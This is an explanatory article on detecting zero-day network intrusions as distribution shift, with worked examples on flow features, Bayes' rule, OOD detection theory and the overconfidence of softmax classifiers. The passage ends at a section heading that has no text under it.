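# Detecting zero-day attacks as distribution shift: telling new attacks from drifting normal traffic, and the limits of classifier confidence

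## Zero-day attacks, network flows and shifting data

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Many of these systems use a machine learning model, trained on past traffic, to classify new traffic as harmless or hostile. However, attackers keep inventing attacks, and the training data has no examples of the new ones. Traffic from a new kind of attack should follow a different probability distribution from the training data, so a detector might catch it by measuring how far it departs from that data. But harmless traffic changes too, and it also departs from the training data when staff install new software or a nightly backup moves to another hour.

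### Packets, flows and ways to detect an attack

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and sizes, and a payload, which holds the content. A detector can inspect every packet, or it can work from summaries called flows. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) defines a flow as the packets that two hosts send each other over some period and that share five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. (A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular service on a machine, such as 443 for encrypted web pages.) For each flow, the monitoring equipment records the start and finish times and the total number of packets and bytes.

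Flows take far less storage than full packets, and they work on encrypted traffic because they ignore the payload. Ignoring the payload is also their weakness, because an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw) often sits there, and a flow record keeps only the payload's size and timing.

The oldest way to automate detection is signature matching. Somebody studies a known attack and writes a pattern for it, and the system checks traffic against that pattern. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of a signature from Snort, an open-source detector, that matches web requests containing the name of the file where Linux keeps its user accounts. Signatures are precise, but nobody can write one for an attack that hasn't been studied.

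Supervised classification replaces the handwritten pattern with a learned one. Engineers collect flows, label each as benign or as a type of attack, and train a model to predict the label. The model can catch variants that a handwritten pattern would miss, but it assigns every flow one of the labels it was trained on.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates. Rimmer and colleagues favour this approach because it can, in principle, detect attack types no one has catalogued. However, it also flags traffic that is unusual but harmless.

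### Two meanings of "zero-day"

In security practice, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw the defender does not yet know about. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix the flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Its examples include flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software. An extortion group was exploiting the suite by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. Security practitioners call a flaw an n-day once it is public and has a patch.

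In most machine-learning papers on "zero-day detection", researchers take a dataset with, say, ten types of attack, remove one type from the training data, and test whether the detector still catches it. A clearer name for the removed type is an unseen attack class, which means a type of attack with no examples in the detector's training data. An unseen class isn't necessarily a zero-day in the strict sense, which depends on what vendors and defenders know about a flaw rather than on what one training set contains.

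An attack can exploit a new flaw without producing unusual traffic, and traffic can also become unusual when no new flaw is involved. In May 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, which Google described as the first confirmed case. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based tool for administering computers. Although the flaw was new, the traffic may have looked normal. Someone who skips the second login step still sends a few requests to a login page and gets a few pages back, so the byte and packet counts could easily fall within the normal range for an administrator. A flow-based detector might therefore miss the attack.

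In a SYN flood, a type of denial-of-service attack, the attacker opens huge numbers of connections and never completes them. Administrators have known about SYN floods since the 1990s, but they are an unseen attack class for a detector trained on port scans (probes that look for open services) and password guessing, with all SYN floods left out. A paper could fairly report that its detector caught them, but that would not be enough to conclude that the detector would have caught the two-factor bypass.

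### Vulnerabilities and exploitation in 2026

Strict zero-days remain rare. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports later figures from the same Google group, which averaged 11 a month from January to August 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025. If the 2026 rate held, the year's total would be about 130.

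The number of published flaws has grown much faster. Each gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) total 109,348 entries from January to 5 December 2026, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. November 2026 had 17,223, more than four times the 2025 monthly average. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

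Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, though estimates differ. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, with 1,363 entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Google's figure for flaws disclosed this year is 0.23%, or one in 431. Much of the gap is probably because VulnCheck's catalogue includes reports from dozens of organisations, several of which specialise in plugins for the website software WordPress.

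Flaws found by AI have so far been about as likely to attract attackers as any others. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. They appear more serious, however. Markovic reports that half of those Google identified let an attacker run code on the target remotely, against 26% of other flaws. It is too early to conclude much from these figures, since exploitation often comes months after publication and many AI-found flaws have no CVE entry yet. The AI company Anthropic has a large programme for finding flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined by 2 November 2026. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms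 Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributed only 442 CVEs to the company.

For someone building a detector, the time between publication and attack may matter more than the number of zero-days. Garrity found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 23.43% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of the CVE entry. That share was lower than in 2025 (28.93%), but the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Google's analysts, quoted by Greig (*Google*, 2026), likewise attribute the rise in exploitation to quick attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. This was an n-day attack, because the flaw was already public, but a detector trained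 a month earlier would have had no example of it. Much of the growth in 2026 is therefore in attacks that are new to the model even though the flaws are publicly known.

### One flow through a classifier

Here is an invented flow, a single visit to a web server, as a detector would receive it:

| Protocol | Destination port | Duration (s) | Packets from client | Packets from server | Bytes from client | Bytes from server |
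|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 443 | 1.8 | 14 | 11 | 2,100 | 9,400 |

Each column is a feature. Real systems often compute dozens more, such as the average time between packets. Designers usually drop the addresses so that the model cannot memorise which machines were attackers in the training data.

Suppose a very small classifier uses three of these features and has three labels: benign, password guessing and port scan. It first puts the features on a common scale by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation:

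- duration: (1.8 − 3.0) / 2.4 = −0.5
- packets from client: (14 − 10) / 8 = 0.5
- bytes from server: (9,400 − 5,400) / 4,000 = 1.0

For each label the classifier then multiplies the scaled features by weights that it learned in training and adds a constant. The result is the logit, a raw score for that class:

- benign: 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 + 1.9 × 1.0 = 3.0
- password guessing: 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.5) + 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.0
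- port scan: 0.5 − 0.6 × (−0.5) − 0.8 × 0.5 − 1.4 × 1.0 = −1.0

Logits can be any size and any sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. With z_k for the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. For this flow the exponentials are 20.086, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 23.172. Dividing each by the total gives 0.867 for benign, 0.117 for password guessing and 0.016 for port scan. The classifier picks the largest, so it labels the flow benign, with a softmax confidence of 0.867.

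A neural network ends in the same way, but extra layers first transform the features into a vector called an embedding. The final layer computes the logits from this embedding instead of from the scaled features.

### The vocabulary of shift

The three probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". This is harmless only under the closed-world assumption that traffic in use comes from the same distribution and the same classes as the training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* and point out that it regularly fails in practice. For example, the classifier wrongly labels one flow from a SYN flood (a single packet, no reply, zero duration) as a port scan, with a confidence of 0.98.

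Open-set recognition drops the assumption that every test class appears in training. In Salehi and colleagues' formulation, a dataset has N classes, the model trains on K of them, and the test includes all N. The model has to label the K known classes correctly and detect inputs from the other N − K. Adding SYN floods to the small classifier's test data makes N 4, while K is 3. The model should still label a port scan as a port scan and should label a SYN flood as unknown.

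An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not it is hostile. The SYN flood is OOD. A flow from video-call software that the company installed last week is also OOD if nothing like it appeared in training.

More specific terms describe what has changed. Write x for the features of a flow and y for its true label, and P for probability:

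| Term | What changes | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x). The labels that go with given inputs, P(y given x), stay valid. | A browser update moves web visits from TCP to QUIC, a newer protocol. The features change and the visits are still benign. |
| Semantic shift | The set of classes. Some inputs belong to a class for which the model has no label. | SYN floods arrive at a detector whose only attack labels are port scan and password guessing. |
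| Concept drift | The link between inputs and labels, P(y given x). | Remote logins at 3 a.m. came almost only from attackers, until the company opened an office in Singapore. |
| Benign drift | The distribution of harmless traffic over time, P(x given that y is benign). | Staff begin to work from home, and long encrypted sessions replace short office connections. |

The terms overlap, and researchers use them inconsistently. Benign drift is often covariate shift, but it becomes concept drift when harmless traffic takes on feature values that used to indicate an attack, as with the logins from Singapore. Some papers call benign drift "normality shift", and security researchers often use "concept drift" for any change over time that makes a model worse. The type of shift also depends on the model's labels. New video-call software is a covariate shift for a detector whose labels are "benign"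 and "attack", but a semantic shift for a classifier that sorts traffic by application. Telling covariate from semantic shift requires the true label of the new traffic, which nobody has when the flow arrives.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 attack flows and 9,000 benign ones, and a detector flags 900 of the attacks and 180 of the benign flows. Its true positive rate, the share of attack flows flagged, is 900 / 1,000 = 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign flows flagged, is 180 / 9,000 = 2%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 900 / 1,080, or about 83%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the mix of attack and benign traffic. Attacks usually make up far less than a tenth of the flows on a real network, so the same detector would have much lower precision there.

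All three numbers also depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each flow a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. The small classifier's score could be the total probability of its attack classes, which was 0.133 for the web visit. Other detectors use a novelty score, which is any number intended to increase as an input becomes less like the training data.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack flow gets a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

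A detector might score three attack flows at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign flows at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack at 0.9 outranks all four benign flows, and the other two attacks outrank three each. The attack therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one attack and one benign flow, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Even with this AUROC, an operator who can tolerate no false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.8, where the detector catches only one of the three attacks.

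## Why unusual traffic is not the same as an attack

An operator cannot tell from a novelty score alone whether a flow is hostile, and no amount of benign training data can change that. An example with a single feature shows why.

### One cluster in two worlds

Suppose a detector reduces every flow to one number. Over a month of harmless training traffic, these numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The next month, 95% of flows still follow N(0,1), but the other 5% form a new cluster that follows N(2,1). The cluster could be a new attack, or it could come from a software update that makes the company's laptops send larger requests, and the numbers would be exactly the same in either case.

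The operator might raise an alarm on every flow above 2, which flags half of the new cluster and about 2.3% of the old traffic. If the cluster is an attack, the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 2.3%. If the cluster is an update, there are no attacks to catch, and the false positive rate is 0.95 × 2.3% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 4.7%.

A more sophisticated rule would not help. Suppose a rule flags a share r of the cluster. In the attack world it misses 1 − r of the cluster, and in the update world it raises false alarms on r of it. These two error rates add up to 1 for any r, so if the worlds are equally likely, the expected error on the cluster is one half. This holds for a threshold, a huge neural network, and a program that processes the whole month of unlabelled traffic before it flags anything, because the whole month looks the same in both worlds. More traffic would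 give a better estimate of the cluster's centre but would not reveal its cause. A more distant cluster would be easier to detect, but no easier to explain. At N(20,1) a detector could pick out every flow in the cluster, and the operator still wouldn't know whether the flows came from an attack or an update.

Han, Wang and colleagues argue in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that detectors trained only on normal data also cannot tell normal drift from a real anomaly until someone labels the drifting samples.

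### The terms that benign data leave out

Bayes' rule shows exactly what is missing. Let π be the base rate, the share of all traffic that is hostile. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the densities of attack flows and benign flows at x, meaning how thickly each kind clusters around that value. Then

P(attack | x) = π p_A(x) / [π p_A(x) + (1 − π) p_B(x)].

We can use benign training data only to estimate p_B, the distribution of benign traffic, as it was last month. In the update scenario, p_B has since become a mixture of 95% N(0,1) and 5% N(2,1), so the old estimate is wrong.

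Take a flow at x = 2, where the old benign density is 0.054. The probability that it is an attack depends heavily on assumptions that the training data cannot check:

| Assumed share of hostile traffic | Assumed distribution of attack flows | P(attack) at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | N(2,1) | 28% |
| 0.1% | N(2,1) | 0.7% |
| 5% | N(−2,1) | 0.01% |

The benign data and the novelty score are identical in all three rows, yet the answer varies by a factor of more than 2,000.

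The same rule is simpler as odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds of attack = [π / (1 − π)] × [p_A(x) / p_B(x)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. At x = 2, with attack flows at N(2,1), it is 0.399 / 0.054, or about 7.4.

### Low density is not the likelihood ratio

Many anomaly detectors fit a model of benign traffic and flag flows that have a low density p_B(x) under it. A small p_B(x) makes the likelihood ratio p_A(x)/p_B(x) large only if p_A(x) isn't small as well, and most strange-looking values are ones that no attack produces either.

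Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make this argument about OOD detection in general. The probability that an input comes from some other distribution is proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) alone is not enough to infer this ratio. They illustrate this with the two distributions used above. Suppose the designer models familiar data as N(μ,1) and has to choose μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the data perfectly. The density then ranks flows by their distance from 0, so a benign flow at −2 gets the same score as a cluster flow at 2, and the AUROC is 0.855.

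A model with μ at −1,000 describes benign traffic terribly but detects attacks better, raising the AUROC to 0.921. Every flow is far out in the model's right-hand tail, so a larger x always means a lower density. No score can do better on this pair of distributions, because the true likelihood ratio, exp(2x − 2), also rises with x.

The improvement depends on a lucky guess about direction. If next month's cluster appears at −2 instead, the accurate model still has an AUROC of 0.855, while the inaccurate one falls to 0.079. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that any test that scores one input at a time does no better than guessing against some set of unfamiliar distributions, even when the familiar distribution is known exactly. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test if its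 assumption about the unfamiliar data is right, but it performs worse against other alternatives.

Density also depends on how an engineer represents the features. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this remains a problem even when the density model has no errors. Suppose benign flows have a density of 0.0004 per byte around 1,000 bytes and 0.00001 per byte around 100,000 bytes. The larger flow then looks 40 times as strange. Because byte counts vary so widely, engineers often replace them with their natural logarithms, which multiplies each density by the byte count. The smaller flow now has a density of 0.4 and the larger one 1.0, so the smaller flow looks stranger, although the traffic is the same. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because both of its densities are multiplied by the same byte count.

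This criticism rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's results should not depend on the representation. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with that principle. Their objection has some merit. An engineer who takes logarithms has judged that a doubling in size matters more than an extra thousand bytes, and that may be sound knowledge about networks. But then the detector works because of that knowledge, and Le Lan and Dinh themselves recommend stating such assumptions explicitly.

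In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method, whereas others had treated it as a patch for density scores that failed. This seems right for network traffic, but the difficulty is then choosing a stand-in for the attack distribution in the numerator, and the ratio will only be as good as that stand-in.

### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable at all

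An operator cannot reliably detect all unfamiliar traffic, even without trying to tell which of it is an attack, unless there is some restriction on what that traffic can look like.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the task learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a permitted set. If the set contains all distributions, the task is not learnable for any non-trivial family of models, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. When the same input can come from either source, no detector can label every such input correctly.

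Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. This second impossibility result applies to families of models with limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension") when the range of possible inputs is too large. For fully connected neural networks, detection in this separated setting is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible flow records is finite, but seven fields with 1,000 possible values each already allow 10^21 combinations, so the guarantee has little practical value. If the list of possible training distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can come close to the best performance on the familiar data and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar data at once. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection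 algorithm".

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, partly because they ask for less. Uniform learnability requires a number of training examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every permitted distribution. Under non-uniform learnability the algorithm may keep collecting examples until it has enough, and nobody needs to know beforehand how many that will be. Their results depend on what one is willing to assume:

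| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| The regions are separate, and the familiar or the unfamiliar density varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
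| The regions are separate, and the familiar one is convex | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| As in the row above, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

(A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar flows is known, a simple algorithm can identify familiar traffic. It draws a ball with that radius around each training flow and labels everything inside the balls familiar. No unfamiliar flow can lie inside a ball, and the balls cover more of the familiar region as training flows accumulate. But if the region has no maximum size, no fixed number of balls is guaranteed to cover enough of it.

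Garov and Chaudhuri show that without the gap, when separation is the only assumption, no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every permitted case, where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error of a detector that calls everything familiar.

Network traffic fits some of these assumptions better than others. Bounded size is easy to arrange. The detector described in *IDSForge* (2026), for example, rescales every feature to lie between 0 and 1. Convexity looks doubtful, because a healthy network may never produce a flow halfway between a nightly backup and a name lookup. A gap is plausible for only some attacks. A SYN flood may well lie far from ordinary web visits, but the two-factor authentication bypass described earlier probably doesn't.

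These theorems address whether traffic is unfamiliar, not whether it is hostile. The cluster at N(2,1) is out-of-distribution in both worlds, so a perfect OOD detector would flag it in both, and in one of them the operator would be investigating a software update.

### Attacks with no novelty to detect

The opposite failure is an attack that looks familiar. In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) describe four situations that a classifier can encounter after deployment, using the example of a model trained to recognise botnet traffic and SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into a web form).

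| Case | What arrives | Is it unfamiliar? | Is it hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic like the training data | No | The classifier's label is usually right |
| 2 | Known kinds of traffic that have gradually shifted | Somewhat | Could be either |
| 3 | Unknown traffic in an unusual region | Yes | Could be either |
| 4 | A new attack crafted so that the classifier mislabels it | Little or not at all | Yes |

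Case 2 causes misclassification only when the traffic shifts in certain directions. In Corsini and Yang's illustration, the SQL injection traffic shifts but is still classified correctly, while the benign traffic shifts into a region where the classifier mislabels it. They want every case except the first to raise an alert, which an expert would then investigate. They expect a well-designed OOD detector to handle cases 2 and 3, but they call case 4 "extremely difficult to detect without any additional information".

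The hardest version of case 4 is an attack whose flows fall among known benign ones. An intruder may deliberately keep the volume and timing of traffic within the usual range, or may log in with a stolen password and use the same tools as the administrators. If the imitation of normal traffic is perfect, p_A(x) equals p_B(x), the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of an attack after seeing the flow remains the base rate π.

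An attack can defeat a particular score without imitating benign traffic perfectly. Suppose benign flows follow N(0,1) and the detector flags any flow more than 2 away from zero. If attack flows are always positive but have the same distribution of distances from zero, the detector flags 4.6% of benign flows and 4.6% of attack flows, which is no better than picking at random. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of construction in their proof. A hundred attack flows together would look suspicious, since about half of a hundred benign flows would be negative, but a score based on one flow's distance from zero can't detect this.

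An attacker who imitates an ordinary user's traffic volume can steal data only as fast as that user normally transfers it. This limits the damage per day, though it may also give the attacker more days before anybody notices.

### Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap

Security researchers made a practical version of this argument long before the theorems. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few machine-learning detectors had made it from research into daily use. One reason they gave was the "semantic gap" between what the detector reports, that some traffic deviates from a profile, and what the operator needs to know, which is what happened and whether it matters. They also pointed out that machine learning is better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding things that don't belong. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary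 mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic.

They also stressed that each site has its own policy. Heavy file sharing might be routine on a university network but a serious breach at a bank, so even with a correct description of the traffic, the operator would still have to decide whether it violated the site's policy.

One response is to have the detector report how the traffic has changed. *IDSForge* criticises systems that compare a single opaque score with a threshold, because their boundary around benign traffic is hard to interpret and goes stale as traffic drifts. Its alternative learns behavioural rules and lets operators confirm false positives while it runs. This should help, because an administrator who reads that requests from the laptops have doubled in size may remember the update, which a bare score of 2.0 would not bring to mind. However, the training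 data are still entirely benign, so a rule can describe how the traffic deviates, but identifying who caused it still depends on what the administrator knows.

Another reply is to give the detector outside knowledge. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reads Sommer and Paxson mainly as a warning that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the diversity of real traffic, and gives their criticism as one motive for systems that retrieve relevant documents and reason about them. That reading is narrower than the original argument, since the problem of the two worlds would remain even if a model generalised perfectly to real traffic. Retrieval addresses this wider problem, because a report on a current attack campaign is evidence about p_A. But an attacker may be able to plant false documents in the collection,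 as the paper's title indicates.

In practice, novelty is often a useful sign of an attack. Corsini and Yang found that existing OOD detectors identified a consistent portion of the malicious traffic left out of training, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the worst-case theorems don't assume. Neither point contradicts Sommer and Paxson. Many attacks do look unusual, so a novelty score is a reasonable way to find candidates, but problems arise when the operator treats every candidate as an attack.

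### Evidence that can break the tie

Extra evidence helps distinguish an attack from normal traffic if it is more likely to appear with one than with the other. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the probability of seeing it in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in normal traffic.

Suppose the operator first thinks an attack and an update are equally likely, then finds that the calendar of planned changes lists an update for those laptops on the morning the cluster appeared. If 60% of clusters from updates have such an entry, and 3% of clusters from attacks have one by coincidence, the odds of an attack fall from 1:1 to 1:20, a probability of just under 5%. Checking the calendar takes little time, but it can mislead if attackers have tampered with the update itself, because the cluster is then both an update and an attack.

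Labels are the most direct evidence. An analyst could investigate ten flows drawn at random from the cluster and find them all harmless. If 30% of the cluster were hostile, the chance of that would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the analyst can be fairly sure the cluster isn't largely an attack. If only 1% were hostile, the chance would be about 90%. An analyst can therefore identify the main cause of a cluster from ten labels and still miss a small attack inside it.

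Resemblance to known attacks gives some information about the missing p_A. A cluster of short, unanswered connections to thousands of addresses looks like a port scan, even if the tool behind it is new. Resemblance helps less the more original the attack is. Li and colleagues saw something similar with images. A classifier given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown" could recognise bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

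Evidence from the host (the machine at the end of the connection) can distinguish cases that are identical on the network. Host records may show which program opened a connection and which account was running it. In the two-factor bypass, for example, the application's log might show a session that began without the second login step. Host evidence is also the best hope for Corsini and Yang's fourth case, where the traffic contains nothing new to score.

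How a change is distributed across machines and time is also informative. In *GESR*, Xu et al. (2026) train a detector on benign traffic only, score each communication between machines, and combine the scores into a ranked list of suspicious hosts. They argue that analysts need a short list more than good average discrimination across all thresholds. Combining scores can reveal a host with many slightly odd connections, none of which would raise an alarm alone. But newly installed software can produce the same pattern, so a high rank is still only a measure of novelty.

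How unusual traffic spreads is better evidence of its cause. An update usually reaches the machines that run a particular program, on a schedule the IT department knows. An intruder may start from one machine and move to whatever it can reach. Some malicious software spreads within minutes, though, and cautious IT departments try an update on a few machines first. If a cluster of unusual traffic appears on 380 of the 400 laptops with the updated program, each time within an hour of a restart, the update is the likely explanation. If the cluster also appears on two servers that have never run the program, an analyst should check those servers first.

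## Why softmax confidence does not reveal an unknown attack

A threshold on softmax confidence can miss unknown attacks because a classifier can assign them high confidence. The small classifier from the first example had a confidence of 0.867 for an ordinary web visit and 0.98 for a SYN flood, a kind of attack that was missing from its training data. A rule that sends every flow below 0.9 to an analyst would flag the web visit but leave the SYN flood labeled "port scan".

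### Softmax only compares the known classes

For the SYN flood, the logits were about −2.7 for benign, −0.1 for password guessing and 4.0 for port scan. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among these three classes, and port scan gets 0.98 because its logit is far above the other two. This means that the flow is almost certainly a port scan if it belongs to one of the three known classes. The SYN flood belongs to none of them, and the softmax calculation does not test for that possibility.

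Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_k) / [exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)] = p_k.

The web visit had logits of 3, 1 and −1. Logits of −97, −99 and −101 would also give a confidence of 0.867.

Even a perfect classifier would have this problem. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and a flow has a density of 0.02 among port scans and 0.0002 among each of the other two classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a port scan is 0.02 / 0.0204, or 0.98. A flow for which all three densities are a million times lower resembles nothing in the training data, but its probability of being a port scan is still 0.98, because the factor of a million cancels.

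Training doesn't help either, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class and so depends only on the same probabilities. A network can raise or lower all its logits by the same amount for any input without changing its loss. The overall level of the logits may still contain some information about novelty, and some detectors use it, but the loss doesn't directly train the network to encode novelty there.

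### Confidence far from the training data

A network's confidence can rise as an input moves away from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this for ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger.

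A unit of this kind is linear except where it switches between zero and the sum. The whole network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

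z_k = α s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k depends on the direction of x. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1.

The result holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

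A classifier with one feature and two classes shows how quickly this happens. Let the benign training flows lie near x = −1 and the attacks near x = 1, with logits of −x for benign and x for attack. The confidence in "attack" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)):

| x | Logits (benign, attack) | Confidence in "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −3, 3 | 0.998 |
| 10 | −10, 10 | 0.999999998 |

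The classifier is least confident about the attacks it trained on and almost certain about a flow ten times as far out.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers. For each image of random noise, they looked for the smallest number by which to multiply the image to bring the classifier's confidence to 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three.

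Some architectures prevent confidence from growing arbitrarily high far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and fade to zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits become equal, and a three-class classifier gives each class a probability of one third. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation also prevents arbitrarily high confidence. It rescales the values inside the network separately for each input, which keeps the logits within fixed limits. Batch normalisation, a similar technique, doesn't guarantee this because it uses averages from the training data, so an extreme new input stays extreme. Limiting the logits is only a partial remedy, because with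 two classes, logits 6 apart already give a confidence of 0.998.

### Byte counts have no upper limit

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. Byte counts, packet counts and durations have no such maximum, and attacks can push them very high. Suppose an attacker uses SQL injection to copy part of a customer database through a web server. The flow lasts 12.6 seconds, with 410 packets from the client and 1,005,400 bytes from the server. On the small classifier's scale these features are 4, 50 and 250, which gives the following logits:

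- benign: 1.0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 50 + 1.9 × 250 = 507.6
- password guessing: 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 + 1.0 × 50 − 0.3 × 250 = −23.3
- port scan: 0.5 − 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 50 − 1.4 × 250 = −391.9

The classifier labels the theft benign, and its confidence differs from 1 only after more than 200 decimal places. Ordinary web visits involve larger replies than port scans or password guessing, so the classifier learned that a flow is more likely to be benign the more bytes the server sends. The training data had no examples to show where that pattern stops holding.

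Engineers often take the logarithm of such features, which makes confidence rise more slowly. Let s be a flow's size relative to a typical flow, and let the two logits be −ln s and ln s. The confidence is then s² / (s² + 1), which is 0.990 for a flow ten times the typical size and 0.9999 for one a hundred times the typical size. Confidence still tends to 1 as s grows, but the attacker now has to multiply the flow's size to get the same effect as a modest addition had before.

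Clipping replaces any value above a cap with the cap itself, which stops the growth in confidence. With a cap at x = 3, confidence in the two-class example never exceeds 0.998. But 0.998 is high enough to pass most thresholds, and the classifier can no longer distinguish a flow at x = 4 from one at x = 4,000. An engineer can keep some of this information by recording which features reached the cap. Rescaling each feature to lie between 0 and 1 in the training data does not cap the values in new flows, which can still exceed 1.

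Hein and colleagues' experiment suggests that clipping alone does not prevent high confidence on noise. When they clipped their magnified noise images to the valid pixel range, the ordinary networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

### Why confidence often works anyway

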